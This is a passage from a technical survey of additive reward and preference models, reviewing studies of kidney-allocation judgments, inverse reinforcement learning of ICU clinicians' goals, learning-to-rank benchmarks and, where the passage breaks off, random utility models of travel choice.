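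DM1's life-years rule is harder to recover because it compares the two patients instead of scoring each one. The rule gives a one-point advantage to gaining 20 years over 10, 10 over 0, and 20 over 0. The model scores each patient's life-years on a curve, where the gap between 0 and 20 must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps, so it can only approximate the rule.

The other judges give a sense of when a correct prediction reflects a correct account of the process:

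- DM3 adds up points for dependents, a rounded logarithm of life-years, and a wait of five years or more. Apart from random choices when the points are level, this is an additive model.
- DM4 works down a list. It compares the rounded logarithms of life-years, looks at dependents only if those are equal, and looks at waiting time only if dependents are equal too. It never adds anything. A sum can still reproduce its choices if one step in life-years is worth more than all the other features combined.
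- DM5 chooses the patient whom more features favour. If A has values 3, 2 and 1 on three features, B has 2, 1 and 3, and C has 1, 3 and 2, with larger values better and the fourth feature equal, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No scoring model can represent that.

The two-stage model was more accurate than logistic regression and the neural network on every simulated judge except DM5, where it would be expected to do poorly. DM4 is a harder case for the idea of cognitive faithfulness, because the curves would predict its choices very well and a reader could easily mistake it for a judge who weighs each factor against the others.

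Cousins and colleagues did not test whether people can read their models correctly. They say that the claim to interpretability needs studies of how well real users understand the curves and whether they trust them. They also say the axioms describe the process a person would ideally follow, since real choices sometimes violate both transitivity and complementarity.

### People who change their answers

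The models may perform so similarly partly because there is little accuracy left to gain. Boerstler and colleagues repeated six pairs of patients throughout the ten days, shuffling the layout to make them harder to recognise, and measured how often each person gave their most common answer to a pair. If someone gives that answer 90% of the time, no model that makes a fixed prediction for the pair can be right more than 90% of the time.

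On average, participants gave their usual answer to a repeated pair 96.1% of the time in Study One and 93.1% in Study Two. These averages include uncontroversial pairs, on which almost everyone agreed and people repeated their answers at least 99% of the time. On pairs that divided the participants, the average was about 86% to 90%. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed in Study Two answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

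Cousins and colleagues removed the repeated pairs before fitting their models, so these figures give only a rough ceiling on accuracy for the randomly generated pairs that remained. They also overstate consistency slightly. Someone who tossed a coin ten times for the same pair would give the more common answer 62% of the time on average, not 50%. If random pairs are about as difficult as the repeated ones, a better account of how people decide could improve on a model with 90% accuracy by only a few points.

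A Bradley–Terry model predicts some of this inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a linear score for each participant. On controversial pairs, people changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close (the correlation between score gap and stability was 0.43). People also took longer to give answers that went against their usual choice, such as 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one pair. Both findings suggest that the inconsistency came more from close decisions than from carelessness.

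But the scores themselves may also change. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate random forest on each session and compared the forests' predictions over every possible pair. Forests from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only about six points more than the 73% to 75% for forests trained on different people. Some disagreement is inevitable with only 60 answers per session, but when the researchers repeated the exercise with a fixed rule applied without error, the forests agreed on 88% to 89%.

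*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is a later, larger study that described each patient by eight features and analysed answers from 404 people who had each completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair of patients 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers called people unstable if both their answers and their fitted models varied more than the median. A neural reward model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for these 153 people than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. In three of four tests, its errors on the unstable group also grew with the number of questions between the training session and the prediction.

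The stable group also changed, but in a more orderly way, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them over the sessions. In an additive model, that would flatten the other curves from one session to the next, and a model fitted to all the sessions would show an average that might not describe any single session. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, or may have worked out what they cared about. A developer should give more weight to the early sessions if people were tired, and to the late ones if they had made up their minds. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

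## Intensive care: reading doctors' goals from treatment records

The kidney surveys asked people to choose between two patients, but hospital records contain no such comparisons. They show which treatment a doctor gave and the patient's measurements a few hours later, so researchers have to infer the doctor's goals. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) used a GAM as that reward. The neural networks in the study are small by current standards.

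A program trained only to copy doctors might learn to give vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) when pressure is low, but it would not learn that the doctors want to keep the pressure above 65. A hospital with different drugs could still use that goal, and a doctor could check whether it is the right one.

The limits of an earlier method show why a GAM was attractive. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also learned a readable reward from treatments for low blood pressure. According to Chang and colleagues, that reward was a decision tree that could handle only five features and matched doctors' actions 64% of the time, compared with 71% for a deep network.

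### From treatments to curves

Chang and colleagues assume that doctors choose a treatment based on the patient state they expect it to produce. Their reward therefore depends on the patient's next set of measurements. This means the first step is to predict those measurements under each possible treatment.

Sicker patients get stronger treatment and also do worse, so a naive predictor would conclude that strong treatment does harm. To correct for this, the researchers train one network to estimate how likely doctors were to give each treatment, given the patient's history $h_t$. They then train a second network to predict the next state, weighting each record by

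$$w_t = \frac{P(a_t)}{\pi_E(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The numerator is how common treatment $a_t$ is overall, and the denominator is how likely this patient was to get it. If doctors give a treatment 10% of the time, the record of a patient who had a 50% chance of getting it has weight 0.2, and the record of a patient who had a 5% chance has weight 2. The correction works only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

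The next step is to train a policy, a rule for choosing treatments, to score well on the current reward. Early in training, a penalty keeps the policy close to a network that imitates the doctors. The penalty fades to zero over the first half of training.

The GAM learns by trying to tell the doctors' steps from the policy's. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ under treatment $a$, it estimates

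$$P(\text{doctor}) = \sigma\big(g(s') + h(s') - h(s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big).$$

Here $g$ is the reward, a sum of one curve per measurement, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy would choose the treatment. The function $h$ is a second GAM. Its gains and losses cancel over a patient's stay, apart from the first and last states, so it can absorb parts of the score that don't affect which policy is best. The logistic function is the same one the Bradley–Terry model uses to compare two options, but here it compares the score of a step with a log-probability. If doctors often give a treatment that the policy rarely chooses, training raises the reward for the states that follow it.

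The policy and the GAM train in turns, ideally until the GAM can no longer distinguish the two kinds of step. At that point, the curves in $g$ describe what the doctors were aiming for. In the model for real patients, $g$ has 29 curves, but none for age or for the treatment itself, so it can't represent a doctor who accepts lower blood pressure in older patients, or one who avoids high doses because of side effects that don't appear in the measurements.

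### A simulation with a known reward

Chang and colleagues first tested the method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator has 1,440 possible patient states and eight combinations of treatments. They wrote an additive reward that gives zero points for normal values and subtracts points for abnormal ones. For example, it subtracts 0.8 points for a low heart rate and 1 point for a high one. They computed the best possible policy for this reward and used that policy to generate 5,000 patient histories for training.

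The table shows how much of the true reward each learned policy earned, counting each step 10% less than the one before. It also shows how far the learned curves were from the true ones, after rescaling each model for the best fit.

| Reward model | Cumulative reward | Distance from true curves |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | −0.894 | 0.282 |
| GAM scoring the current state | −0.931 | 0.358 |
| Full neural network | −0.947 | |
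| Full network scoring the current state | −0.919 | |
| Linear | −6.449 | 0.471 |
| Expert (best possible policy) | −0.883 | 0 |

The GAM's policy was almost as good as the expert's. The linear reward failed because the best straight line through a curve that is low at both ends is nearly flat. Over a full 20-step stay, the linear reward's policy lost about 0.7 points per step, roughly the penalty for one vital sign being abnormal all the time, while the GAM's policy lost about 0.1. The full network did slightly worse than the GAM, but the test favoured the GAM because the true reward was additive.

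The GAM's curves were much less accurate than its policy. The linear model's curves were nearly flat, so its distance of 0.471 is probably close to what a model would get if it had learned nothing about the shape of the true curves. The GAM's distance was only about 40% lower. When Chang and colleagues repeated the test with less weight on future steps, the GAM that scored the current state and the one that scored the next state both earned −0.357, against −0.356 for the expert, although their curves were at distances of 0.421 and 0.345, respectively. A policy can be nearly perfect even when the curves are wrong, because many different rewards lead to the same treatments.

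The simulation was also an easier test than a real hospital. The simulated doctors always chose the best treatment, and the method used the simulator itself to predict the next state, so it made no prediction errors.

### Equal accuracy, opposite goals

The real data came from 9,404 stays in intensive care by patients treated for hypotension, or low blood pressure. Chang and colleagues divided each stay into two-hour windows. In each window, doctors could give fluids, vasopressors, both or neither, with four dose levels for each treatment. The table shows how often each policy chose the same combination as the doctor, in percent:

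| Reward model | Scoring the next state | Scoring the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| GAM | 74.7 | 74.2 |
| Full neural network | 74.4 | 73.8 |

Direct imitation, which uses no reward, scored 72.0%. The standard deviations in the table are between 0.3 and 0.9 points, so the choice of reward model made no clear difference.

The curves, however, were very different. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and the GAM's reward drops sharply once lactate rises above 2, while the linear reward rises with lactate. The GAM's reward also rises as the Glasgow Coma Scale score goes from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully conscious), but the linear reward falls. The linear reward is higher for lower systolic pressure (the peak pressure at each heartbeat), although doctors were giving these treatments to raise it. Chang and colleagues discuss 16 measurements, and by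 their descriptions the linear slope goes the wrong way for ten of them, compared with about eight if each direction were chosen at random.

Although the reward has many wrong signs, it matches doctors well, and most of that agreement comes from imitation. When Chang and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the policy close to the imitation network, the GAM's agreement with doctors fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. Choosing at random among the 16 dose combinations would give about 6%. The reward may still explain the gain of nearly three points over direct imitation, but the linear reward produced the same gain.

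The policies also treated patients differently despite their equal accuracy. The linear policy prescribed only fluids. The GAM's policy prescribed both fluids and vasopressors, as doctors did, but more often and in higher doses. Its most common choices were medium doses of vasopressors and high doses of fluids. Chang and colleagues suggest that the predictor may show a change in the patient only when the dose is large. The form of the reward may also contribute to the high doses, because it includes no penalty for treatment, so a larger dose lowers the score only if the predicted measurements get worse.

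### Why the linear slopes flip

Chang and colleagues think the signs flip because a linear model can't fit curves. If it fits one feature badly, it can reduce the error by changing the slope of a correlated feature, even to the wrong sign. Here is a small example with four equally common kinds of patient. Raised lactate lowers the reward by 2 points, very high lactate lowers it no further, and liver damage lowers it by another 0.2.

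| Lactate | Liver damage | True reward | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 0 | −0.33 |
| Raised | No | −2 | −1.33 |
| Very high | No | −2 | −2.33 |
| Very high | Yes | −2.2 | −2.2 |

The best linear fit subtracts one point for each step up in lactate, which penalizes patients with very high lactate too heavily. Only those patients have liver damage, so the linear fit offsets part of the error by *adding* 0.13 points for liver damage. A GAM fits all four rewards exactly, with the right sign for both features.

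Compensating for curves can't be the whole explanation, because a slope also flipped in a simulation where the true reward was linear. With less weight on future steps, the linear model learned the wrong direction for glucose. Its policy still earned 0.343, against 0.345 for the expert, so the glucose slope must have had little effect on which treatments were best. The treatments therefore gave the model little information about that slope. Some of the ten wrong slopes on real patients could have the same cause, and replacing lines with curves would not fix those.

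### Faults in the GAM's curves

The GAM's plots also contain clear mistakes. The reward stays high at a systolic pressure of around 200, which is dangerous. It is also high when blood oxygen is below 80, and at a heart rate of 20. Chang and colleagues describe the first two as artefacts and say that a heart rate of 20 is probably too low to deserve a reward. They attribute the systolic error to the decision trees inside their GAM, which tend to produce a flat curve where it should turn down.

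The training method could also produce such errors. The GAM receives real measurements for the doctors' steps but predicted ones for the policy's steps. If the predictions stay too close to the average, an extreme value suggests that the step came from a real record, and the GAM can learn to reward that value even if no doctor wanted it. This is a realistic concern, because the researchers had to change the predictor's loss function to stop it predicting values near the average. The problem could not have appeared in the simulation, where the predictions came from the simulator itself.

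A full neural network could have the same faults without anyone noticing. With the GAM, a doctor can see that the systolic curve is wrong and correct it before training a new policy, but would need to look at other curves too. A patient with a systolic pressure of 200 usually also has a high mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat), and the GAM's curve for mean pressure falls once that pressure exceeds 100. The total reward may then discourage such high pressure even though the systolic curve on its own seems to encourage it.

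### What agreement with guidelines can prove

The true reward is unknown for real patients, so Chang and colleagues compare the curves with normal ranges and with a reward that clinicians had designed for mean arterial pressure and lactate. The curves for both measurements match the clinicians' reward well. For instance, the reward increases as mean arterial pressure rises above 65 and decreases above 100, the same range the clinicians chose.

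The wider comparison is weaker evidence. An appendix shows all 29 plots, but the researchers describe only 16 and don't report how many of the 29 agree with guidelines. If they chose the clearest examples, the rate of agreement among those 16 overstates the rate for all 29. They also judged the agreement themselves after seeing the curves, and people looking for a bend near a threshold can easily find one.

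Many of the ranges come from general health websites such as Healthline and WebMD, and at least one may be in the wrong units. The listed range for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is 2.1 to 8.5, which is the normal range in millimoles per litre. American hospitals generally use milligrams per decilitre, for which the normal range is about 6 to 24. Chang and colleagues count a sharp drop in the curve near 8 as a match with the upper limit of the listed range. If their data, which come from an American hospital, were in milligrams per decilitre, that drop is near the bottom of the normal range.

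Even a perfect match with the guidelines would not prove that the method had found the doctors' goals, because guidelines describe what doctors should aim for, which may differ from what they do aim for. If doctors in this hospital deliberately kept some patients outside the normal range, a correct reward would differ from the guideline. A better test would be to have the doctors write down their targets before seeing any curves, then compare all 29 curves with those targets. Another would be to mix the learned curves with upside-down copies and see whether doctors pick out the real ones.

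Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that doctors mostly choose well. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when some don't. They learned a reward from the records of 4,488 patients with hypotension, removed the half of the treatment histories that departed most from it, and learned the reward again. Their reward scores each of 200 groups of similar patient states, so it has no curves. The 25 lowest-scoring groups looked sicker under the second reward than under the first, with an average lactate of 5.3 instead of 4.5. This suggests that poor decisions had made the first reward less accurate. But the procedure identifies poor decisions by their departure from the consensus, so a mistake that most doctors make would stay in the data.

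### Later additive models in medicine

Later work has mostly made the value function additive instead of the reward. A value function scores a state and an action by the total reward expected from then on, while the reward scores only one step. In *Nonparametric Additive Value Functions*, Emedom-Nnamdi, Smith and colleagues (2023) fitted an additive value function to smartphone data from 67 people recovering from spine surgery. They didn't have to learn the reward, which was the negative of the patient's daily pain score. The action was whether to walk more or less than the patient usually did before surgery. Their model adds up functions of pairs of features, and every pair includes the same chosen feature, such as age.

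The fitted curves favour walking more, especially soon after surgery, which agrees with standard advice. They also wrongly show value rising when a patient travels more than 150 kilometres in a day, probably because the few patients who travelled that far were in little pain. Pain may also distort the walking result, since people in less pain may walk more. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues warn against relying on the results without measures of uncertainty, which their method doesn't yet provide.

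An additive reward doesn't guarantee an additive value function. Suppose a reward has separate curves for blood pressure and lactate. If future blood pressure depends on today's pressure and lactate together, so does the expected future reward. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues say that in their simulation the value function is additive under any policy, but this holds only if later actions don't depend on several features at once. It holds for the random actions they used to test the curves. In a separate comparison, their method beat neural networks when they chose the most important feature to include in every pair. When they chose a less important one, it did about as well as the networks with 100 training episodes and worse with 1,000.

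Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem of having many measurements but few patients. They fit a separate set of curves for each action and use a penalty that can remove a feature's whole curve. They prove that the error grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, provided that few features matter and the value function is additive. In one simulation, they added 76 irrelevant features to a task with four real ones. The true value was about 33.5. An earlier method's typical error reached 358 in one setting, while theirs remained stable even though the true value function wasn't additive. These tests measured the estimated total at a single state, so they don't show whether the individual curves were right.

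In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) also built a reward for intensive care from a sum. They had a language model write a weighted sum of scores for individual measurements, with less weight on old readings. The reward for a step is the change in this sum minus a penalty for the treatment, which Chang and colleagues' reward lacks. A person can read the formula, but it reflects the language model's medical knowledge rather than doctors' choices.

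*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) returns to learning rewards from comparisons. A language model reads each patient's discharge summary and rates the patient's course from 1 to 5. A reward model then learns from pairs of patients with different ratings, using a version of the Bradley–Terry loss. Each patient's total reward is a sum over time steps, and an unrestricted neural network computes the reward at each step from 48 measurements and the treatment. Replacing that network with a GAM would split the total by measurement as well as by time. Training a GAM this way would not require assuming that doctors chose well, but its curves would depend on the language model's ratings.

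## Search ranking: what leaving out interactions costs

A search engine scores each document and lists the highest scores first. Its scoring function works like a reward model: it is trained to match the order people would want, and only the differences between scores affect the result. Search datasets are also much larger than the kidney studies, which had a few hundred answers per person. Web30K, a public dataset from Microsoft, has about 19,000 training queries with 2.3 million documents. With that many examples, unrestricted models can learn real interactions, so their lead over a sum of curves is a better estimate of how much leaving out interactions hurts the ranking.

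Web30K describes each document by 136 features, such as its PageRank (a score based on which pages link to it) and how often people clicked on it for the same query. The dataset is old, but *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark. Web30K's labels are relevance ratings from 0 to 4, not choices between documents. Because the ratings lie on one scale, the preferences they imply can't form a cycle. A private dataset from the Chrome Web Store is closer to choice data, because its labels are clicks and installations. These depend partly on the store's ranking, since people click more on whatever appears first.

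The usual measure of ranking quality, nDCG@10, adds up credit for the top ten documents and divides by the credit for the best possible order:

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{\text{best possible total}}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{2^{y_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $y_i$ is the rating of the document in position $i$. A document rated 4 earns 15 points in first place and 9.5 in second, while a document rated 0 earns nothing anywhere. Scores below are percentages, so 100 is a perfect ranking. They measure something different from accuracy on pairs, and one can't compare a loss of one point here with a loss of one point in the kidney studies.

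### A small network for each feature

In *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020) built Neural RankGAM, a neural additive model for ranking. Each feature has its own network with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. This gives 177 parameters per feature, compared with 6,401 in the standard neural additive model. Larger networks hardly improved the results.

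Zhuang and colleagues trained it on a smooth approximation of nDCG. nDCG depends on the order of the documents, and a small change in a score usually leaves that order unchanged, so it gives no direction for adjusting the curves. The approximation estimates a document's position as one plus a sum over the other documents in the list, where each adds the logistic function of its score minus this document's score. A document that scores far below two others and far above the rest gets a position close to three. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same function of score differences, apart from a scale factor.

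They compared this with regression, in which the model tries to predict each document's rating and the loss is the squared error. The table gives nDCG@10:

| Model | Training loss | Web30K | Yahoo | Chrome Web Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, one feature each | Regression | 35.96 | 73.89 | 36.72 |
| Neural networks, one feature each | Regression | 36.54 | 73.98 | 38.60 |
| Boosted trees, one feature each | Ranking | 44.37 | 75.04 | 39.27 |
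| Neural RankGAM | Ranking | 45.09 | 75.33 | 38.93 |
| Neural RankGAM with context weights | Ranking | | | 42.84 |

On Web30K, changing only the loss, from regression to ranking, raised the neural model's score from 36.54 to 45.09, with the same number of curves to read. Zhuang and colleagues explain that regression puts much of its weight on differences among poor documents, which hardly affect the top of the list. It also fits differences in document quality between queries, which don't matter when ranking the documents for a single query.

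However, the gain was only 1.35 points on Yahoo's data and 0.33 on the store's, and even the Web30K gain may be due more to how well the regression models were trained than to the ranking loss. In *ILMART*, Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues (2022) later trained an explainable boosting machine on Web30K that scored documents one at a time, without a ranking loss. It reached 45.66, almost the same as the 45.73 they measured for Neural RankGAM. They may have calculated nDCG slightly differently, since they gave a full score to any query with no relevant documents. But Neural RankGAM's score changed by less than a point between the two papers, so this is unlikely to explain the difference of nearly ten points between the two papers' boosted trees.

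The ranking loss did make the plots more informative. Zhuang and colleagues measured a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the documents in each list and recording how far nDCG@5 fell. They compared this drop with the vertical range of the feature's curve, excluding the most extreme values. Features with taller curves tended to matter more in the model trained to rank, but height was a poor guide to importance in the regression model. Some of the regression model's tallest curves could therefore belong to features that barely affected the ranking.

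### Weights that depend on the query

Some things that should affect a ranking are properties of the search, not of any document. They include the user's region, language and type of device. Zhuang and colleagues call these context features. Giving them curves of their own does nothing, because those curves would add the same amount to every document's score and cancel, as properties of a question do when a judge compares two answers. Zhuang and colleagues therefore use the context $q$ to set a weight on each document feature's curve:

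$$r(q,x) = \sum_j w_j(q)\, f_j(x_j).$$

They give the example of a local search, where distance may matter more to someone looking for a hotel, and relevance may matter more to someone looking for a convention centre. Suppose the weights on distance and relevance are 0.7 and 0.3 for hotels, and the reverse for convention centres. Two places with the same curve values then change order:

| | Distance curve | Relevance curve | Score as a hotel | Score as a convention centre |
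|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| Place B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.45 | 2.05 |

Within one search the weights are fixed, so the score is still an exact sum of contributions. Across searches, context and document features now interact, but only by stretching or flattening one shared set of curves. A conditional GAM tree can instead give each group curves of a different shape. Some reward models for language compute similar weights from the user's question.

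To get the weights, a small network for each context feature outputs one number per document feature. A softmax function makes these numbers positive and scales them to sum to one, and the model adds up the results for all the context features. Zhuang and colleagues chose the softmax because negative or very large weights would make the curves hard to interpret. But this means context can never reverse a preference. The model still cannot represent a judge who likes short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones, because a positive weight on a curve that favours short answers favours them for every question. A designer could avoid this by entering length twice, so that one curve could rise and the other fall, and weighting the two curves according to the question. The reader would then have to combine both curves to see the effect of length.

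On the Chrome Web Store data, where the context features were the user's region, their language and the path of their visit, the weights raised nDCG@10 from 38.93 to 42.84. The weights can also be plotted as a grid with a row for each region and a column for each document feature. The rows for the United States and Britain look alike, which is plausible but doesn't show that the weights are right. Zhuang and colleagues report no unrestricted model on this dataset, so the gain shows that context matters but not how much accuracy is lost by keeping the weights simple.

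### Five line segments per curve

Zhuang and colleagues replaced each trained curve with a function made of five line segments, because even a small network takes longer to evaluate than a few straight lines. They call this step distillation. The program lists up to 101 candidate corner points, at the percentiles of the feature's values in the training data. It adds corners one at a time, always choosing the one that brings the segments closest to the original curve. Then it tries swapping each chosen corner for another candidate, and stops when no swap improves the fit.

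Distillation cut the time needed to score all the Web30K test queries from 303 seconds to 13. nDCG@10 stayed at 75.33 on Yahoo and fell from 42.84 to 42.39 for the store model. It fell more on Web30K, from 45.09 to 44.15, where the score for the top position alone fell from 44.31 to 41.63.

In the plots, the Web30K segments closely match the original curves wherever there are many documents. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the loss in ranking quality comes from the sparse regions, where the fit is worse and where some of the highest-scoring documents may lie. Distillation minimises average error over all documents, but the top of a ranking can depend on rare ones. Judging a curve by eye has the same problem, because a small discrepancy at the edge of a plot can look harmless and still change which document comes first.

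### Adding selected pairs

Zhuang and colleagues also trained an unrestricted neural network on Web30K, which scored 47.31, 2.22 points more than Neural RankGAM. But this network was a weak baseline. A similar network scored 48.21 when they fed it the outputs of the additive model's curves, so the first network had not extracted all the useful information from the features.

Lucchese and colleagues used a stronger starting point, LambdaMART, a standard method for ranking with boosted trees. LambdaMART learns from pairs of documents and gives more weight to pairs whose order has a large effect on nDCG. Its trees normally combine features freely. Lucchese and colleagues restricted them in three steps:

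1. *Learn the curves.* Each tree may use any feature for its first split, but must use the same feature for all its other splits. Trees for the same feature add up to one curve. On Web30K this step produced 914 trees and used only 79 of the 136 features.
2. *Find the pairs.* The program continues boosting with tiny trees that split exactly twice, on two different features. It stops when the trees have used 50 distinct pairs, then throws these trees away and keeps the list of pairs.
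3. *Learn the heat maps.* The program goes back to the curves from step 1 and adds new trees, each of which may use only one pair from the list. On Web30K it added 451 trees, covering 46 of the 50 pairs.

The 79 features form 3,081 possible pairs, so the choice of pairs matters. Boosting picks the split that helps most at each round, so it tends to find the most useful pairs early. Lucchese and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply with the first few pairs and then levelled off.

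Step 2 considers only features that already have a curve. This rule, known as heredity, keeps the search small, but it can miss a feature that matters only in combination. Suppose half the judges' queries call for long documents and half for short ones, and the two effects cancel on average. Step 1 might then never give length a curve, so step 2 would not consider it for a heat map. The rule always excludes features that depend only on the query, because their curves cancel when documents for the same query are compared, so step 1 gains nothing by using them. ILMART therefore can't discover the kind of interaction that Zhuang and colleagues built into their context weights, unless the designer relaxes the rule.

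### How much of the gap the pairs close

Lucchese and colleagues tested their models on Web30K, on Yahoo's data and on Istella-S, a dataset from an Italian search engine. The table gives nDCG@10:

| Model | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural RankGAM | 45.73 | 75.07 | 69.18 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 45.66 | 77.29 | 66.90 |
| ILMART, curves only | 47.05 | 77.21 | 72.36 |
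| Explainable boosting machine with pairs | 48.01 | 77.36 | 69.71 |
| ILMART with pairs | 49.55 | 77.57 | 74.04 |

They report that an unrestricted LambdaMART model scores close to 52 on Web30K. If one takes the figure as exactly 52, the curves alone fall short by 4.95 points, and the 46 pairs recover 2.50 of them:

$$\frac{49.55 - 47.05}{52 - 47.05} \approx 0.51.$$

So about 1.5% of the possible pairs close half the gap. The other half must come from the remaining pairs, from combinations of three or more features, or from differences in training. The estimate is rough because the unrestricted score is given only as "close to 52". If it were 51.5, the pairs would close 56% of the gap.

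Some of the apparent loss in ranking quality from additivity in the earlier work came from how the curves were trained. Without any interactions, ILMART's curves score 1.32 points higher than Neural RankGAM on Web30K, which is about a fifth of the gap between Neural RankGAM's score and 52. If we compare only one additive model with one unrestricted model, we can easily mistake a poor fit for a limit of additive models.

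The benefit of pairs also varies with the data. They added 1.68 points on Istella-S but only 0.36 on Yahoo, where the curves alone may already be nearly as good as an unrestricted model. The loss on Web30K may not carry over to another set of features, so a developer would need to fit both kinds of model to measure it.

### Reading 79 curves and 46 heat maps

*DNAMite* (2024), which presents an additive model for predicting survival times, defines a transparent model as one that a collection of simple plots describes completely. According to the paper, models with feature pairs meet this standard only under certain conditions. The definition doesn't limit the number of plots, but ILMART's Web30K model needs 125. At two minutes per plot, a reader would need more than four hours to study them, and would then have to remember how they fit together.

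Combining the curves and heat maps is harder. In a purely additive model, a feature's curve shows its whole effect. Once the model includes pairs, a feature's effect is its curve plus a slice through every heat map that includes it, and the position of each slice depends on the document's other features. Each of the 46 heat maps covers two features, so a feature appears in slightly more than one on average, and a feature that boosting picks repeatedly will appear in several.

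A heat map can also contain effects that belong in the features' individual curves. Lucchese and colleagues plot one for two click counts, the number of clicks on a page overall and the number for this query. The contribution is larger when both counts are higher, and they present this as easy to understand. But a contribution that rises with both features doesn't by itself show an interaction. Suppose a map has four cells worth 0, 1, 1 and 2 points, with 0 for low values of both features and 2 for high values of both. Di Cecco's four-score test gives $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$, so one could move everything in the map into the two curves without changing any score. If the last cell were worth 3, the test would give 1, and the map would contain an interaction.

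The usual remedy, similar to centering a curve, is to shift the values in each heat map until every row and column averages zero, and add what was removed to the curves. Each map then shows only what the two curves can't express. Without this step, two models that give identical scores can have very different plots, and a reader of the click-count curves may underestimate how much clicks matter.

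An additive model makes it easier to check why one document ranked above another. The program can list all 125 contributions to the difference in their scores and sort them by size, and a few often account for most of the difference. This helps with a complaint about a particular result, but is less useful for finding a fault that no one has reported, which requires looking at the plots.

Neither approach works if the features have no names. Yahoo published its data without saying what the features mean. ILMART's 153 curves for that dataset show exactly how each feature affects the score, but a reader can't tell whether it should have that effect.

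Another option is to make the heat maps simpler. *BAM* (2026) restricts every function of two features to a simple formula. On ordinary prediction tasks, such models matched standard GAMs and came close to models with unrestricted heat maps, provided they included the right pairs of features. One example predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic with three graphs and a constant. The paper doesn't test ranking, but if the result carried over, a reader could at least understand each map at a glance.

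### Ranking models since 2022

The gap between additive models and LambdaMART has since narrowed. Nardini, Perego and Veneri (2025), in *Explainable, effective, and efficient learning-to-rank models using ILMART*, report that ILMART matches unrestricted LambdaMART when it uses slightly more curves and heat maps. The scores from 2020 and 2022 are therefore best read as showing how far early versions fell behind. Matching LambdaMART still requires heat maps and a larger set of plots, so a model with only single-feature curves remains behind on data like Web30K.

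The size of the gap depends heavily on the competitor. *DenoiseRank* (Wang, Nakov and Liang, 2026) reports an nDCG@10 on Web30K of 51.46 for LightGBM's implementation of LambdaMART and 46.46 for RankLib's. That five-point difference is as large as the entire loss from leaving out interactions in Lucchese and colleagues' comparison, so ILMART's curves alone would appear to rank no worse than RankLib's version. *Metric-agnostic Learning-to-Rank via Boosting and Rank Approximation* (2026) notes that many researchers have claimed record results by comparing their methods with weaker implementations such as RankLib.

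LambdaMART is also no longer the strongest ranker on this dataset. Wang and colleagues list these scores on Web30K:

| Model | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Rankformer | 51.27 |
| LambdaMART (LightGBM) | 51.46 |
| DASALC | 52.88 |
| NeuralNDCG | 53.49 |
| DenoiseRank | 54.60 |

DenoiseRank starts with random relevance scores and removes the noise in steps until it has a ranking. Its network processes all the documents in a list together, so one document's score can depend on the others. Wang and colleagues found that it did much worse without this ability. DASALC and Rankformer also compare documents within the list, although Rankformer scored slightly below LambdaMART.

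Part of DenoiseRank's lead therefore comes from not scoring each option separately. Ordinary reward models, additive or not, do score options separately, and so does LambdaMART. Because LambdaMART can also combine a document's features in any way, it is the fairer comparison for estimating how much worse a reward model performs when it is additive.

Other researchers have kept the unrestricted ranker and used an additive model to explain it. In the master's thesis *Explanations for black-box rankers with Generalized Additive Models*, Wang (2024) describes GAMs as the leading type of interpretable ranker but says that they can be slow and overfit when there are many features. Wang trains a neural ranking GAM to imitate another model's ordering of a list of documents and checks how closely the two orderings agree. The unrestricted ranker keeps its accuracy, but the GAM's curves describe the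 GAM rather than the ranker it imitates.

All these comparisons give both kinds of model the same features, so they measure how much performance is lost by adding up the features' effects, but not how much is lost when the features miss something. An ordinary reward model for text takes the whole answer as input. An additive model given only a list of measured properties could therefore fall further behind than the Web30K results suggest, even if it included every useful pairwise interaction.

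## Travel choices: curves learned from trips people made

The ranking models learned from relevance ratings and clicks, which take almost no effort. Travel diaries record choices on which people spent time and money. Transport researchers have fitted utility functions to such choices for about fifty years, usually linear ones, so travel data are a good test of what curves add. The data also show how far one can infer preferences when nobody controlled the options people faced.

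### Random utility models

A random utility model gives each way of travelling a utility

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $V_i$ is a score computed from things the researcher can measure, such as time and cost, and $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything else. The traveller takes the option with the highest $U_i$. If the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the choice probabilities follow a softmax:

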